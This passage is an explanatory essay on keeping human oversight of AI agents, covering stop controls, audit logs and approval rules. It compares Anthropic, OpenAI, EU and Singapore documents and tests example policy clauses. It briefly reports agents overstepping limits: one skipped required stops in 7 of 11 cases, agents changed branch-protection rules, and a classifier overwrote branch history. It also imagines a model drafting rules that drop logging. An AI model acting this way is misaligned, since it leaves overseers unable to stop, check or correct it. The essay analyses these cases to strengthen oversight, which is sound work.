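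Finally, the reviewer must be able to stop further work, and the agent shouldn't control whether that happens. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a coding workflow in which the main agent checked its own project for changes that no task had declared. It was instructed to stop if it found any. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those cases. Many of the changes were harmless, and six of the 11 cases came from a program that synchronises files, but the agent was still deciding for itself when the rule applied. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should do the check and enforce the stop, though they haven't tested this.

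Stopping one agent may not be enough. OpenAI halted the tests involved soon after it investigated the July alert, but did not shut down all its work with that family of models until 23 July. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since found. A company therefore needs a list of what is running and a way to stop related agents together.

Some work is also too fast for anyone to interrupt. One of Manji's agents merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds, and the tests on six of them did not start until 8 to 11 minutes later. This did no harm, because the combined change still needed passing tests and a new approval before it could enter the main branch. In the overnight update, if the colleague discovers at eight in the morning that the backups are gone, they should be able to stop the agent, withdraw its access and hold back its other changes without first reaching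 the developer.

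## Writing a rule that reduces check-ins and keeps oversight

A team that wants its agents to ask for confirmation less often eventually has to put a rule in writing, perhaps in a permission file, a company policy or a supplier contract. The wording matters because a rule that removes a prompt can also remove the record of the action, or the power to stop it, without anyone noticing. Current documents from AI companies and governments mostly treat prompts, records and the power to stop an action separately, and none of those discussed here requires a person to approve everything an agent does.

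### What current documents require

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, describes how the company wants them to behave. It says that on long tasks Claude should try to avoid waiting for a person, for example by making choices that are clear and reversible, but should be cautious before destructive actions. In the overnight update, Claude should therefore edit the package list without asking but hesitate before deleting the backups. This guidance relies more on the model's judgement than on a fixed list of actions that need approval.

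The constitution is firmer about people's ability to intervene. Claude should not undermine people who have the proper authority to check it, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. If Anthropic asks it to pause or stop, it should comply, though it may object openly. Anthropic reasons that doing nothing is rarely harmful. That is less certain for agents, because one that stops partway through a database change can leave the data half updated, so a good stop control has to leave the work in a safe state.

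OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), relies more on limits agreed beforehand. An agent should stay within its *scope of autonomy*, which sets out what it and the user have agreed it may do and when it must pause for approval. It should also control side effects, such as changing files that the task didn't mention. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the model should fill in missing details itself within those limits. The agent therefore needs approval where the agreed scope calls for it, but not at every step. OpenAI also forbids its models to make avoiding shutdown a goal of their own. These points come from the October 2025 version, and the wording may have changed in the version dated 18 August 2026.

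Both documents guide a model's behaviour, so neither can guarantee that a log exists. That depends on whoever runs the harness.

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months in most cases, so deleting transcripts after about 30 days, as Claude Code does, would probably be too soon. Under Article 14, people must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. The two articles require advance approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

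A July 2026 change to the Act postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most coding agents fall outside both groups, so the Act wouldn't normally require a log of the overnight update.

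Singapore's guidance comes closest to calling for approval in advance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also notes that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. Its four levels of human involvement range from approving every action to observing the agent and perhaps auditing its actions afterwards. In between, a person might approve every payment, or only those above a set amount.

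IMDA also counts logging and monitoring among the core components of an agent, and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The current version of its guidance suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response time is useful to track because a reviewer who approves a long contract in two seconds has probably not read it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks and insurers, published two documents in 2026 that differ in how binding they are. In July it proposed a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR covers what an agent may do, how to assess an action before it runs, and what records to keep for review and repair. It doesn't set supervisory expectations.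 WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that SAFR covers when to involve a person.

The guidelines that MAS issued on 7 October set expectations for all kinds of AI, not just agents. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the controls include human oversight and monitoring, in proportion to the risk, and that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance on agents. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, institutions need an inventory of their AI uses and a way to assess risks by October 2027, and have another year to meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control. A bank still has to decide for itself which of an agent's actions need approval.

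| Document | Approval in advance | Ability to intervene | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution for Claude | Mostly left to Claude's judgement | Claude should obey a genuine request to stop | Up to whoever runs the agent |
| Model Spec | Where the agreed scope calls for it | The model must not aim to avoid shutdown | Up to whoever runs the agent |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | Required for high-risk systems | Required for high-risk systems |
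| IMDA framework | Recommended for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Depends on the level of human involvement | Recommended |
| SAFR | Proposes checks before an action runs | Proposes when to involve a person | Proposes records of each decision |
| MAS guidelines | In proportion to risk | Human oversight expected | Inventory and monitoring expected |

One of Anthropic's rules protects people's ability to intervene without requiring them to approve each action. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, a French news report, describes changes to Anthropic's usage policy that take effect on 12 November 2026. If a company uses Claude to control equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to monitor and stop it, and the equipment must go into a safe state if the AI is disconnected. Nobody has to approve each movement of a robot arm, for example.

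### What a complaint about prompts can justify

Users being tired of prompts is a good reason to ask them for confirmation less often, but not to shorten log retention, narrow monitoring or remove a stop control. Logging and monitoring don't interrupt users, and a stop control takes no time until someone uses it.

If anything, approval fatigue is a reason to strengthen these controls, because the team depends more on them when people stop reading prompts.

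There can be other reasons to change logging and monitoring. Logs may hold passwords or personal data, so it can make sense to limit who can read them and perhaps to delete some parts early. Monitoring can also produce too many alerts, and a security team that gets hundreds of false alarms will start to ignore them. But these problems need their own remedies and evidence, since a survey of developers who dislike prompts isn't evidence that a security team gets too many alerts.

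Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but its constitution lists three situations in which clear rules make the most sense: when mistakes would be serious enough that people need predictable behaviour, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Logging and stop controls fit all three. An agent that decides for itself what to record may leave out its worst mistake, and an attacker who takes control of the agent would try to turn the log off first. Asking before every routine edit fits none of the three, so a drafter could reasonably give the agent some freedom over when to ask, while requiring the harness to keep a record whatever the agent decides.

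### When an AI system helps write the rules

AI systems already help write some of the rules that govern them. Anthropic credits several Claude models with contributing to the constitution, although people wrote most of it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude also uses the constitution to produce training examples and rank possible responses, which can help train later models. Changing the constitution's wording may therefore affect both how a model behaves and what later models learn. On a smaller scale, agents at Bashi AI changed the rules that protected their team's main branch.

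Suppose a company asks a model to improve the policy on when the model must ask for approval. The model could accurately report that users approve almost everything and that jobs stall overnight. It could then propose a shorter policy that removes most of the prompts and, for simplicity, most of the logging. The evidence would support removing the prompts but not the logging.

This could happen even if the model had no aim of reducing oversight. If its training rewarded finished tasks, or reflected the ratings of users who dislike interruptions, it might favour rules with fewer obstacles. Anthropic puts human oversight first partly because training is imperfect and could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. Such a flaw would also affect the rules the model drafts. This argument is based on incentives, not on an observed case of a model weakening an oversight clause.

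A bad rule can do more damage than a bad command because it applies to every later action, and the person approving it may read it no more carefully than a confirmation prompt. If the rule removes only prompts, people can still use the log to find out what went wrong and correct the rule, but if it also removes the log, they lose much of the evidence they would need. A team should therefore be far more willing to accept a model's advice about prompts than its advice about logs.

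Involving models in the drafting is useful because an agent's records may show which prompts users never refuse and which questions it could have asked before they left. A model can point these out and suggest wording, as long as people decide what to adopt and can see everything the draft removes.

### One clause and two revisions

The following example clauses don't come from any company's policy. An "external action" is one that affects anything outside the agent's own copy of a project.

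The original clause requires approval for every external action:

> Before each external action, the agent must tell the user what it intends to do and wait for approval. The harness must record the action, the approval and the result in the audit log. The user may stop the agent at any time.

A broad revision removes the prompts and much else:

> To avoid unnecessary interruptions, the agent may take external actions consistent with the user's request. It may summarise significant actions when it finishes. The user may ask the agent to stop.

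A narrow revision removes only some of the prompts:

> The agent may take an external action without waiting for approval if the action sends nothing outside the organisation except to approved sites, and if the harness can undo it for at least seven days without losing anyone else's work. Before any other external action, the agent must tell the user what it intends to do and wait for approval, while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The harness must show the user each action as it happens and record the action, the rule or approval that allowed it, and the result in the audit log. A named reviewer must check these records every working day. The user may stop the agent at any time.

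| | Original | Broad revision | Narrow revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before every external action | Never | Before actions that the harness can't safely undo or that send data to unapproved sites |
| Who decides whether an action may run | The user | The agent | The harness for reversible actions, the user for others |
| Notice | Before each action | Optional summary at the end | As each action happens, or before it if approval is needed |
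| Record | Action, approval and result | None required | Action, rule or approval, and result |
| Later review | None required | None required | Every working day |
| Stopping | At any time | By asking the agent | At any time |

The broad revision gives a good reason, "to avoid unnecessary interruptions", but that reason justifies only removing the wait. The phrase "consistent with the user's request" then lets the agent decide what it is authorized to do. Such judgments can be wrong, as when Anthropic's classifier treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

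"May summarise significant actions" lets the agent decide whether to report and which actions are significant. The summary also comes after the task is finished, when the user can no longer refuse anything. In the overnight job, an agent that deleted the backups might report only that it had freed some disk space, or might report nothing.

The new clause omits the requirement to keep a log, and nothing in the wording marks the removal. Someone who reads only the new clause may never notice, so reviewers should compare the old and new wording line by line.

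The change to stopping is also easy to miss. "May stop the agent" describes a power that the harness can enforce, for example by ending the process, while "may ask the agent to stop" relies on the agent to carry out the request. A well-trained agent should comply, but the user shouldn't have to depend on that when something has already gone wrong.

The narrow revision is more than twice as long as the original because it describes what replaces the missing approvals. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it can decide what to do). The narrow revision gives the agent more autonomy but doesn't enlarge its action-space. In the overnight job, the agent could update a settings file outside its own copy of the project if the harness had saved the old version. It would have to wait before deleting the backups, because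 they couldn't be restored, but it could keep updating other packages.

This wording has weaknesses too. Software may mark an action as reversible when it isn't, and an agent can leak a secret through an approved site that lets people post files. The seven-day limit is arbitrary, and a team should set it according to how long its backups last and how quickly its reviewers work. For an agent that mostly handles bookings or orders, the narrow revision might remove few prompts, as Waghmare and Sufi found with their reversibility rule.

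### Five questions for a proposed change

A team can test any proposal to loosen a rule with these questions:

1. Which complaint does the change answer? "Less friction" is too vague to identify one. If the proposal also shortens the life of the log, the team should ask whose complaint that answers. For both revisions above, the complaint is about time and interruptions, so it can't justify the broad revision's silence on logging.

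2. Which part of oversight capacity does it touch? The team should check logging, monitoring, interruption, reversal and audit separately. The narrow revision removes some chances to refuse an action beforehand and leaves these five in place. The broad revision affects all of them, including reversal, since people can't repair changes that they don't know about.

3. What replaces the lost veto? The answer might be a sandbox, an automated reviewer or a scheduled human review, but "the user can check the log" isn't enough. Under the narrow revision, an action that runs just after Friday's review gets its check on Monday, with four of the seven days left for repair.

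4. Who checked the evidence, other than those who benefit from the change? The checker needs the data and the authority to say no. If a model drafted the proposal, another copy of the same model isn't an independent check.

5. How can the team reverse the change? Ideally, the new rule expires after a trial period, such as 90 days, and the old one returns unless someone decides to renew it. The team should also settle beforehand what would end the trial early. It can restore a prompt in a minute, but if it stops logging for three months, restoring the old rule won't bring back the missing records.

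Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code does well on most of these questions, and users can switch back to manual approval. It does less well on the fourth, because Anthropic ran the supporting experiment itself.

The same questions can show that a prompt should stay. In an opinion piece for The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. But he accepts that a checkpoint where people rarely intervene may still be necessary for audit or accountability. A low refusal rate is therefore a reason to examine a prompt, but not enough reason to remove it.

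### A proposer's interest doesn't make a proposal wrong

A team would be wrong to reject a change just because the person, company or model that proposed it would benefit. Pan's employer may sell more software if banks use more agents, but his argument about naming risks is still sound. Users also benefit from fewer prompts, and they know best which ones waste their time. A team that ignored everyone who stood to benefit would probably keep every useless prompt.

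An interest in the outcome can affect which evidence people look for and which they leave out. To see how much this can matter, suppose half of all proposals to loosen a rule are sound, and a neutral drafter finds convincing evidence for 90 per cent of the sound proposals and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. If that drafter presents convincing evidence, the chance that the proposal is sound is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent.

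Suppose a drafter who benefits from the proposals looks only for favourable evidence, and makes a convincing case for 95 per cent of the sound ones and 80 per cent of the unsound ones. A convincing case from this drafter raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent, so the team learns very little from it, though the proposal may well be right. If an independent reviewer who is as reliable as the neutral drafter also supports the proposal, the chance rises to about 84 per cent, provided that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's.

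Independent review also takes time, and a team that demands it for every small change may frustrate users into turning off prompts altogether. The amount of review should therefore depend on what the change affects. A developer could decide alone to stop approving edits on her own branch, since she can discard the branch. A change to logging, monitoring or the stop control should need the agreement of someone who gains nothing from it, even if it shortens the rule by only one line.
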